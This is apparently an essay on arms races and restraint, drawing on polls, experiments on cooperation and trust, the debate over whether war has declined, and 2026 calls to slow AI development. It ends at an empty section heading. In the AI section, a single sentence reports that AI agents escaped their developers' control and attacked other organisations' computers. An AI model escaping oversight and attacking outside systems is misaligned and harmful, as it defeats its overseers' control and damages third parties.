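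Much of the recent fall from 56 to 35 per cent may come from the new "not sure" option, which a third of respondents chose in 2025. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who thought the bombings justified fell from about 62 per cent in 2015 to 53 per cent. The large change came between 1945 and 1990. Respondents in the earlier polls also answered a slightly different question, about whether they approved of the bombings rather than whether the bombings were justified.

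Because the war is over, people who condemn the atomic bombing of Japan today don't have to weigh it against the lives of their own sons in an invasion. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, therefore gave Americans a choice that resembled the one in 1945. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can continue the invasion and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to force a surrender.

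The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported the main results from a talk by Sagan. About 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60 per cent approved of one that would kill two million. Somewhat fewer said they would have preferred the strike themselves, so some people were willing to back a president's decision that they wouldn't have made. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most Americans now find nuclear use unthinkable, an idea sometimes used to explain why nobody has used these weapons since 1945.

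Later studies qualify these findings but do not overturn them. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment in a 2020 study. They found that most Americans thought it wrong to target civilians, and that prompting people to think about this reduced support for the strike. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino published a comparison of the American, British, French and Israeli publics. Many people in all four countries were willing to use a nuclear weapon when it was more likely than a conventional one to destroy its target, so the Americans were not unusual.

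The polls and the experiment together suggest that, since 1945, people's judgement of a past bombing has shifted more than their willingness to bomb when their own soldiers are in danger. That willingness may have fallen too, because perhaps 85 per cent of Americans would have approved of bombing in the Iranian scenario had they been asked in 1945. The preemptive strike game showed a similar gap between attitudes and actions, since some players who preferred mutual restraint struck anyway. Polls in which people say they want AI development to slow down may likewise not predict what they would support if they felt threatened.

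### Whether leaders are different

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, but few citizens will ever make such a decision. If leaders judge threats differently from citizens, studies of the public may not help predict what leaders would do.

Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites, such as legislators and officials, and on ordinary citizens. The effect of the experimental treatment differed significantly between the two groups in only 19 of them, or 11.7 per cent. In 43 years of foreign policy polls, he found that elites and the public often disagreed, but largely because the two groups differ demographically. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, reanalysed the experiments and found that the result held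 in many checks.

This supports using surveys to learn about leaders, but with some caution. Researchers can seldom recruit many politicians, and a small sample can hide a real difference. The comparisons also concern how people react to a change in the scenario. A hawk and a dove might both become 10 points more willing to fight after the same provocation and still be far apart.

Views on nuclear use also differ by sex and age, which matters because most leaders of nuclear-armed states are older men. In Pew's 2025 poll, 51 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women thought the atomic bombings were justified, as did 48 per cent of people over 64 and 27 per cent of those under 30. Even leaders picked at random from among older men would be more accepting of nuclear use than the public as a whole.

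People who become leaders have wanted power and beaten rivals to get it, and some routes to office seem to favour risk-takers. Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found in 2015 that national leaders who had once been rebels were more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Fighting a government from a weak position may attract people who tolerate risk, or it may teach rebels to value an independent deterrent.

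In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues reported that serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more prone than other citizens to keep investing in a failing project. This is worrying for weapons programmes, which tend to continue after the fears that started them have faded. But Curtis Bram found in five experiments that American local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. Committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing. These experiments concerned domestic politics, but they suggest that competition can make politicians less scrupulous even if they start out no worse than their voters.

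Leaders' decisions also depend on the people around them. Kertzer and colleagues estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 American officials and studied 2,685 discussions between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views. Groups don't reliably correct individual mistakes. In three large experiments on biases such as discounting a rival's offers and gambling to avoid losses, groups were as biased as individuals. In another experiment, groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and they changed their minds less when they received new information.

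### What office does to people

It is hard to tell whether holding office changes people or whether those who seek it were already different. One study addressed this by comparing Zambian politicians who had narrowly won an election with others who had narrowly lost, since luck largely decides close contests. The winners were more inclined to return favours in behavioural games, apparently because holding office had taught them to reciprocate. This might make them better at keeping a bargain, but also quicker to retaliate. The study covered only local politicians, so its findings may not apply to leaders who command missiles.

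Power may make leaders more fearful. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that American officials' sense of their country's power helps explain how threatening they found the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong, judging by the language of internal Cold War documents. In an experiment with Americans, rising power also made participants perceive more threat than declining power did. The result recalls the button game, in which teams of three attacked lone individuals more often than they attacked other teams. If the link between power and fear holds generally, a government that races ahead to feel secure may feel no safer once it leads.

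Leaders can also learn to be less afraid. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire. He later wrote in his memoirs that he was surprised to learn, during his first years in office, that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. He had assumed that American intentions were obviously peaceful. From January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, he spoke more often about the two countries' common interests.

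Gorbachev also had to revise his views. After their first meeting, in 1985, he reportedly called Reagan a political dinosaur. He refused to give up medium-range missiles unless Reagan limited his planned missile defences, but dropped that condition in February 1987. That December the two men signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan about the "evil empire" in 1988, he said he had been talking about "another time, another era".

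Reagan was in his seventies, and neither his nor Gorbachev's basic temperament is likely to have changed much. Their beliefs about each other did change, partly because they met and could see each other's concessions. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, so Gorbachev had strong reasons to cut military spending whatever he thought of Reagan. He was not wholly trustworthy either, since he was hiding a huge germ weapons programme at the time. Many American officials took his concessions for a tactic or a sign of weakness, which is consistent with the attribution error. Reagan didn't need to trust Gorbachev completely to sign a treaty with inspections. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russian violations.

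### A cautious public with unchanged leaders

If the public has become more reluctant to race but leaders have not, voters could still affect the outcome by changing what leaders have to lose. In the earlier example of two rivals deciding whether to hold back, a leader needed to be 67 per cent sure that the other side would hold back before doing the same. If voters punish racing enough to reduce its value by 1 whatever the rival does, racing alone is worth 2 and a shared race is worth 1. The leader then needs to be only 33 per cent sure.

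But voters who dislike racing may dislike falling behind even more. If they punish a leader whose rival gets ahead, the leader's payoff from holding back alone falls from 0 to −3, and the threshold goes back up to 67 per cent. Probably few American voters wanted a nuclear arms race for its own sake, but fear of a missile gap still made restraint politically dangerous.

How a leader explains restraint also affects public support, according to a 2015 experiment in China by Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. Chinese respondents were more willing to accept concessions in a territorial dispute when their leader appealed to the country's peaceful identity, said conflict would harm its development or accepted United Nations mediation. When the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, approval was lower than when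 he gave no reason for the concession. Pressure meant to stop a rival from racing can therefore make it harder for the rival's leader to stop.

Leaders may also be wrong about what the public wants. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public from 2004 to 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. A leader who makes the same mistake might refuse to join an international agreement because he wrongly expects voters to reject it.

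Even a leader who judges threats accurately answers only to some people. American voters can remove a president, but they cannot choose who runs the Chinese Communist Party or a private company, and weapons programmes are often secret. Public caution is most likely to slow a race if the people deciding can lose their jobs for racing, the work is visible enough for others to object, and the rival's leaders face similar pressure. Otherwise, even if a poll found a real change in millions of people, we could learn almost nothing from it about what the few dozen decision-makers will do.

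## Whether dispositions have changed across generations

Leaders grow up among the people they later govern, so a lasting change in a population should eventually reach its government, even if unusually ambitious people still run it. The change could come through genes or upbringing. Genes have had only about three generations to change since 1945.

### How far inherited dispositions could have moved

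Animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average across their whole generation. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. The response, *R*, is the change in the trait's average from that generation to the next.

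Suppose that less suspicious people have slightly more children, so that parents are on average 0.05 standard deviations less suspicious than their generation as a whole. (About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) Twin studies of personality often find a heritability of around 0.4. Average suspicion would then fall by 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.02 standard deviations a generation, and by about 0.06 over the three generations since 1945.

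Hardly anyone would notice a drop in suspicion of 0.06 standard deviations. Suppose players in a laboratory game strike first when their suspicion exceeds a fixed level. If half would have done so in 1945, about 48 per cent would now. The share of people at least two standard deviations more suspicious than the 1945 average would fall from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent, so there would still be plenty of people eager to start a race.

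The assumed heritability may be too high. David Cesarini and colleagues estimated in 2008, from Swedish and American twins, that genes explain only 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in people's behaviour in a trust game. The assumed strength of selection is at least possible. Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that genetic variants associated with more schooling had become rarer in Iceland, by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade, because people who carried them had fewer children. But that finding concerns schooling, and trusting people may not have more children.

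Selection can work much faster when somebody controls who breeds. In the 1950s Dmitri Belyaev's team in the Soviet Union began breeding farm foxes, selecting only for tameness towards people. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, some foxes were wagging their tails within six generations, and some had floppy ears and white spots that nobody had selected for. Breeding only from the tamest tenth of each generation gives a selection differential of about 1.75 standard deviations. With the same heritability of 0.4, tameness would rise by 0.7 standard deviations a generation, 35 times as fast as the change in the human example.

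### Tameness and ancient DNA

Some researchers think humans went through a slower version of the same process without a breeder. *Elephants as an animal model for self-domestication* explains the hypothesis that selection against aggression made humans such unusual animals. The idea is hard to test because researchers had proposed only one other self-domesticated species, the bonobo, before this paper added elephants.

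The process would also be very old. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old, have short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* reports that some researchers read these features as signs that early *Homo sapiens* was already more docile than its ancestors. If they are right, humans became tamer long before the first battleships and still raced to build them.

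The usual biological explanation is that selection for tameness alters the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that helps form the stress system and parts of the face. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* describes several objections, including that the features of domestication vary between species and that many seem unrelated to these cells. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that domestic animals changed mainly because people disrupted the animals' wild mating patterns. They note that other researchers doubt there is any common set of changes to explain.

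In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that early humans domesticated themselves by jointly killing the bullies in their groups. He describes humans as much less hot-tempered than chimpanzees but very good at planned violence. Arms races depend on planning and cooperation within each side, so a species that became less hot-tempered but stayed good at organised attack might be even better at them.

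Ancient DNA offers more direct evidence of recent selection. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. It looked for genetic variants that had steadily become more or less common in ways migration and chance could not explain. It found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, mostly within the last 10,000 years. Earlier studies of this kind had each found at most about 20.

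Some combinations of variants have shifted by about one standard deviation over that time. Those that predict schizophrenia today became rarer, and those that predict good performance on cognitive tests became more common. But these predictions are based on data from people in industrial societies, and a variant now linked to test scores may have spread for another reason. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* also notes that it is not yet clear what made each gene useful in prehistoric times.

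Genetic variants under natural selection were three to eight times as likely as comparable random variants to affect blood, immunity and inflammation. Akbari and colleagues detected no such excess for behavioural traits, though their estimate does not rule out one of up to about 46 per cent. Disease seems to have shaped recent human evolution much more clearly than the need to get along with strangers did.

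The pace also rules out much change since 1945. If the change was steady, one standard deviation in 10,000 years would be 0.008 standard deviations in 80 years and about a quarter of one since Thucydides wrote. The typical selected variant had a frequency of 13 per cent and an advantage or disadvantage of 0.86 per cent a generation, so three generations would change its frequency by only about 0.3 percentage points.

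These people lived in one part of the world, but *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) also looked for selection in East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. It found 31 clear signals, many shared between regions. Inherited human nature is therefore still changing, as Machery's definition allows, but far too slowly to explain any difference between the leaders of 1945 and those of today.

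### An old psychology with new weapons

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that this slowness is dangerous, because technology has enlarged what people can do without changing what they care about. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could harm only those nearby, and they evolved moral feelings suited to that life. People still care most about their families and the near future, feel little more for a thousand strangers than for one, and feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. Persson and Savulescu add that great harm is easier to do than great good, since a person who could kill a hundred people in an afternoon can rarely save a hundred.

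Persson and Savulescu accept that moral education helps, but think it has progressed less than technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. They therefore want research into drugs or genetic treatments that might make people more altruistic and fair.

The breeder's equation supports their claim that inherited psychology has lagged behind technology, but that doesn't mean conduct must lag too. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that evolution gave humans a flexible psychology, which leads them to extend concern to outsiders when they are safe and withdraw it when they are threatened. Thucydides held a similar view. If so, a society can become more generous within a few generations without genetic change, but a frightening rival may undo the improvement.

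More altruism might not stop a race. Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared for other people, and a leader who cared more about his citizens could find it even harder to leave them defenceless. Treatments to increase altruism would also need to make people less afraid of rivals, and a government that gave them only to its own leaders would be taking a risk much like disarming alone. No existing drug reliably reduces that fear. A 2005 experiment suggested that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more trusting, but a larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect.

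### Cooperation in six decades of experiments

Learned dispositions can change much faster, as Americans' falling approval of the bombing of Hiroshima suggests. Polls measure only opinions, but psychologists have also recorded behaviour by having students play much the same games since the 1950s. A cross-temporal meta-analysis pools many such experiments from different years to see whether average behaviour has shifted.

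*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) pooled 511 American studies in which strangers played either the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game. In the public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each member does better by giving nothing. The researchers measured cooperation as the share of players who cooperated or the share of money they gave.

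Researchers estimated how cooperation varied with the year of the study, allowing for differences such as whether players could talk, punish each other or play repeatedly. Cooperation rose from about 38 per cent in 1956 to 46 per cent in 2017, according to Discover Magazine's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing*, although many people had expected it to fall.

The corresponding Chinese study, *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), covers a much shorter period and found a faster rise in cooperation.

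| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1956–2017 | 1999–2019 |
| Studies | 511 | 254 |
| Participants | 63,342 | 29,249 |
| Estimated cooperation, first and last year | 38% and 46% | 33% and 45% |
| Yearly rise in the odds of cooperation | About 0.5% | About 2.4% |

The Chinese rise took less than one generation, so natural selection cannot have caused it. It must be due to something people learned or something about the experiments.

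Both trends are statistically significant, but the American one is small and uncertain. Cooperation started at 38 per cent, and the data are consistent with a rise of anywhere from just over 1 percentage point to more than 13. The supplement to *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* shows that the year of the study alone explains only about 2 per cent of the variation in cooperation. Letting players communicate raised cooperation by as much as the American trend would in a century.

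The American rise may also have ended some time ago. One analysis that allowed the rate of change to vary over time showed an increase from 1968 to 1999 and no clear change from 1999 to 2013. A more flexible analysis showed no clear change in any period, probably because each period contained too few studies.

To look for causes, the researchers compared cooperation in each experiment with conditions in American society five and ten years earlier. Cooperation was higher after periods when wealth, urbanisation and income inequality were greater and more people lived alone. In Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years*, Giuliana Spadaro suggests that individualism may help, because independent people have more need to trust strangers. This is plausible, since people who live alone in a city have to deal with strangers.

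But almost anything that rose steadily over those decades would have matched the rise in cooperation. When the researchers removed the long-term trends and compared the remaining fluctuations, none of the ten social conditions they tested correlated with cooperation. The check was rough because it reduced 660 results to one figure a year, but it leaves little direct support for any of the proposed causes.

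The Chinese study has the same difficulty. Ten measures, including income, internet use, university attendance and the divorce rate, were all associated with greater cooperation. The study's preprint, *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), suggests that more complex economies make people depend on strangers, and that education helps people understand the games. It also mentions that Chinese students hear a lot of official praise for cooperation. The students may have come to value cooperation themselves, or they may have learned that professors hope to see it.

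Students made up 626 of the 660 American samples and most of the Chinese participants. American students and non-students cooperated about equally, but 34 non-student samples are too few to establish whether cooperation among non-students changed in the same way. The kind of person who becomes a student also changed as universities expanded, particularly in China. Half of the Chinese results date from 2014 or later, so the estimate for 1999 depends on relatively few early experiments.

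*Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* found that Chinese students' scores on empathy questionnaires fell between 2009 and 2019, while cooperation was rising. American students' scores fell from 1979 to 2009, though Sara Konrath and colleagues later found that scores had risen since about 2008. Questionnaires record how people describe themselves, so students may have become harsher judges of their own empathy. Or people may cooperate for reasons that have little to do with sympathy.

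### Falling trust and the illusion of moral decline

While American students were cooperating a little more, Americans were becoming less trusting. In 1972, 46 per cent told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted. By 2018 the figure was 34 per cent, and Pew found the same level in 2023–24.

*Experiences matter* (Fairbrother, Mewes and colleagues, 2021) followed the same Americans through three rounds of the survey between 2006 and 2014. Job loss, income and confidence in political institutions all affected people's trust in others, while changes in their social ties made no clear difference. So trust responds to what happens to people, which suggests that better experiences could restore it. The share of Danes who said that most people can be trusted rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009.

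People nearly everywhere seem to believe that others are becoming less moral, which is different from distrusting them. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert drew on surveys from at least 60 countries and found that people had believed this for at least 70 years. Yet when pollsters asked people over the decades how moral others were at the time, the answers stayed about the same. If morality had fallen for 70 years, those ratings should have fallen too.

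Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute the illusion of moral decline to two biases. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, so the present looks bad, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, so the past looks better. If this is right, people should see less decline in periods they cannot remember, and Nordot reports that they tend to think the decline began around the time they were born.

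Ratings could have stayed level even if people became kinder, because people may also have come to expect more of each other. A white American who called his neighbours decent in 1950 may not have held racial segregation against them, while his granddaughter would.

Liu, Spadaro and colleagues (2026), in *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China*, compared beliefs of this kind with behaviour. They explained the prisoner's dilemma to 628 American and 449 Chinese participants and asked what share of people would have cooperated in various years. Silicon Canals reports that participants earned a small bonus for estimates within 5 per cent of a benchmark based on real experiments.

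The table compares their guesses with cooperation in simple, one-round versions of the game played within about eight years of each date.

| Year | American players | American guesses | Chinese players | Chinese guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 51% | 53% | No studies | 60% |
| 1980 | 57% | 49% | 58% (one study) | 57% |
| 2000 | 52% | 45% | 63% (one study) | 44% |
| 2010 | 55% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
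| 2020 | 53% | 40% | 41% | 36% |

Americans estimated the level of cooperation in the 1960s almost exactly but underestimated the 2020 level by more than 13 percentage points. As Mastroianni and Gilbert would expect, participants in both countries perceived a decline in cooperation since they were born but no clear decline before then.

The figures for real players also make the rise in cooperation found by the meta-analyses less reassuring. In these one-round games, American cooperation hardly changed between 1960 and 2020, and Chinese cooperation was slightly lower around 2020 than around 2010. The Chinese figures come from only 29 studies, some counted at more than one date, and aren't adjusted for differences in study design. But the results still matter, because a one-round game with a stranger is closer to a contest for a decisive weapon than most public goods games are.

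It is therefore roughly right that Americans now cooperate more while expecting less cooperation from others, but the two parts of this claim rest on different kinds of evidence. The trust surveys recorded people's opinions at the time. Liu and colleagues asked people in the 2020s to judge earlier decades, so their figure for 1960 doesn't measure what players expected in 1960.

Similarly, Yang, Liu and Chen (2025) found in *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs*, across 12 studies with 2,615 participants, that people overestimate how strongly others believe that one side's gain must be another's loss. Two governments that both see room for a deal may fail to propose one because each thinks the other sees only a contest.

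### When distrust outweighs goodwill

Someone who cooperates in a one-round prisoner's dilemma must care about something besides the money, and may go on cooperating even if he expects less in return. In a security dilemma, both sides like mutual restraint best, but whether each holds back can depend on whether it expects the other to, so a small fall in trust can cancel the effect of an improvement in character.

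Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, model goodwill as a moral penalty for mistreating an honest partner. Players in their model cooperate if they are confident enough that the partner is honest. The same idea applies to the earlier example of two rivals, where mutual restraint was worth 4, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. If racing against a rival that is holding back would trouble a leader by an amount *m*, racing alone is worth 3 − *m*. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth (3 − *m*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The leader should therefore hold back if *p* is at least 2/(3 + *m*).

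Without such scruples, the trust threshold is 67 per cent. Suppose a leader in 1960 had none but held back because he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the rival would do the same. His successor two generations later has more scruples (*m* = 0.5), which lowers her threshold to 57 per cent. But she grew up in a less trusting country and sees only a 56 per cent chance that the rival will hold back, so she races. If the rival's leaders have changed in the same way, both countries now race, even though their leaders have more scruples than the predecessors who held back.

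The 14-point fall in this example is about as large as the fall in Americans' guesses between 1960 and 2020. To make up for it, *m* would have to reach about 0.57, more than half the original difference between mutual restraint and racing alone. The example's numbers are invented, and trust in fellow citizens differs from trust in a foreign government. Still, an eight-point rise in cooperation over 61 years doesn't seem to show enough goodwill to offset a large loss of trust.

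If distrust is partly an illusion, though, accurate information could reduce it quickly. Telling people that 53 per cent of players cooperate, when they had guessed 40, would change the choice of anyone whose threshold for cooperating lay between those figures. It would not change the choice of a government that needed to be 67 per cent sure. Governments also can't check how often their rivals secretly keep their word.

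### Whether war has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes the best-known argument that people have become less violent. He points out that homicide rates in western Europe have fallen from dozens per 100,000 people a year in the Middle Ages to about one. Governments have abolished slavery and judicial torture across most of the world. The great powers used to fight each other regularly but have not done so since the Korean War in the early 1950s.

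Pinker attributes what he sees as a decline in violence to stronger states, trade, literacy and a widening of sympathy. He does not think people's genes have changed enough to matter. In his view, human nature contains both violent and peaceful motives, and modern conditions favour the peaceful ones. Even if he is right about every trend, the change is in learned dispositions and institutions, and different conditions could reverse it.

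His critics accept most of the evidence on homicide and object mainly to his claims about war. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths, so a quiet period can be just a gap between them. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined about 2,000 years of conflicts and estimated in 2016 that wars with more than ten million deaths come about once a century on average. If such wars occur at random at that rate, there is a 45 per cent chance of going 80 years without one. They also argued that the average death toll in the historical record understates the danger, because the worst possible wars have not happened yet.

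Casualty figures for ancient wars are unreliable. Pinker ranks an eighth-century Chinese rebellion above the Second World War in deaths relative to world population, but his figure of 36 million deaths comes from a drop in the census count, and officials may have lost track of many of those people. In a 2018 paper, Aaron Clauset avoided this problem by using only wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He simulated many histories in which the underlying risk of war never changed, and long quiet periods like the one after 1945 were not unusual in the simulations. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

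In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller examined how often countries fight when they are able to. Most pairs of countries, such as Bolivia and Nepal, have no means of fighting each other, so counting wars per pair can make the world look more peaceful as the number of countries grows. He found that countries able to fight had not become steadily less likely to do so. Conflict became more common during the Cold War and less common after it. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to escalate.

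Pinker replied to Taleb that he had never claimed another great war was impossible. His defenders can add that a test which needs two centuries of peace to detect a change will miss most real changes. In 2020, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård looked at the sizes of all the wars in the record, not only the largest, and reported evidence that wars had become less deadly. Their best estimate for the date of the change was 1950.

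A simple calculation suggests why this dispute is hard to settle. Suppose that world wars used to come at random, about once every 50 years on average, and that the rate may have halved since 1945. The chance of no world war in 80 years is about 20 per cent if the rate stayed the same and 45 per cent if it halved. The peace is therefore a little more than twice as likely if the rate halved, so someone who first put the chance of that change at 10 per cent should now put it at about 20 per cent. Pinker's critics are right that the peace proves little, but it is modest evidence in his favour.

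Recent years have been violent by post-Cold War standards. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. It recorded about 129,000 deaths in battle, or about 1.6 per 100,000 people worldwide, compared with more than 20 in 1950, during the Korean War. World military spending reached about 2.7 trillion dollars in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. It rose by 9.4 per cent after inflation, the steepest increase since at least the end of the Cold War. That was about 2.5 per cent of the world's economic output, well below the share of around 6 per cent in the early 1960s.

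### Peace and racing together

Even if war has declined, racing may not have. Britain and Germany were at peace throughout their naval race. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so their four decades of rivalry look like a success in a count of wars, but by the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them.

Nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more destructive, so leaders with the same character as those of 1914 would have had good reason to avoid it. Fear of such a war can also make a leader unwilling to fall behind in the race. Racing may even have helped to keep the peace, since each side knew the other could destroy it. If so, fewer wars could be a sign that governments had raced harder.

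Military spending is a somewhat better measure, but it can rise without a race, because a government is fighting a war or paying its soldiers more. A government can also race for a new technology while spending only a small share of its national income on it, as the United States did for the atomic bomb. A more useful record would list the tempting and dangerous technologies that governments could have built in each generation, and how many they turned down when they feared a rival.

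## The calls to slow the AI race in 2026

Artificial intelligence will appear on any such list, but in early December 2026 it was still unclear whether it would be an example of racing or of restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI models, asked the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for "pacing", which means slowing the improvement of the most capable models without halting it.

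Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. AI agents had also escaped their developers' control that summer and attacked other organisations' computers. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He now thought an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

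He proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic undertook only the first step by itself.

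### From the first essay to the second

The technology blogger Trent (2026) notes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that leaders at rival companies agreed within hours, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The American and Chinese governments did not support the calls to slow the race. On 14 September President Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail America needed, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026) quotes both men in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, along with an analyst who thought China's president, Xi Jinping, did want a serious dialogue about the safety of advanced models. The two countries had not yet agreed on basic matters such as which models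 to test and how.

Leading Republicans in Washington also put the rivalry with China first. On 15 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its advantage over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the companies to be accountable for what they built but also thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) collected these remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

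Trump hosted Xi in Washington from 24 to 26 September. They agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also started a regular dialogue on AI but did not resolve the competition over technology, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Amodei's essay can't have done much to bring about the talks, because Reuters had already reported plans for them over the summer, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

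On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

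Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. Xi had moved some way, at least in tone, from his spokesman's earlier remark about "fear-mongering".

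Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a rule aimed at data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, where Chinese companies had rented computing power to train their models. Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) reports that China condemned the rule as economic coercion that went against the two countries' understandings.

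On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law on advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI, and pace the development of the most capable models. This time he also announced that Anthropic would slow some of its own work.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who promised what | Did it slow AI development? |
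|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators | No |
| 24–26 September | Washington summit | Both governments would set up an AI incident channel | No |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies would adopt internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside audit and oversight by independent directors | No |
| 16 November | Chip rule | No promises, but exporters and some foreign data centres would need American licences | Possibly in China |
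| 19 November | Shenzhen meeting | Both governments would draw up a plan for better relations | No |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and delay training its next model | Slightly, at Anthropic |

Embedded evaluators could still matter a great deal, because a company that promises to slow down needs a way to prove that it has. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because governments require it. AI evaluators would work alongside colleagues who may earn several times as much, and many would later apply for jobs at the company they were checking. Amodei seems to accept part of this criticism, because his proposed law would make the evaluators compulsory.

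### How much Anthropic slowed down

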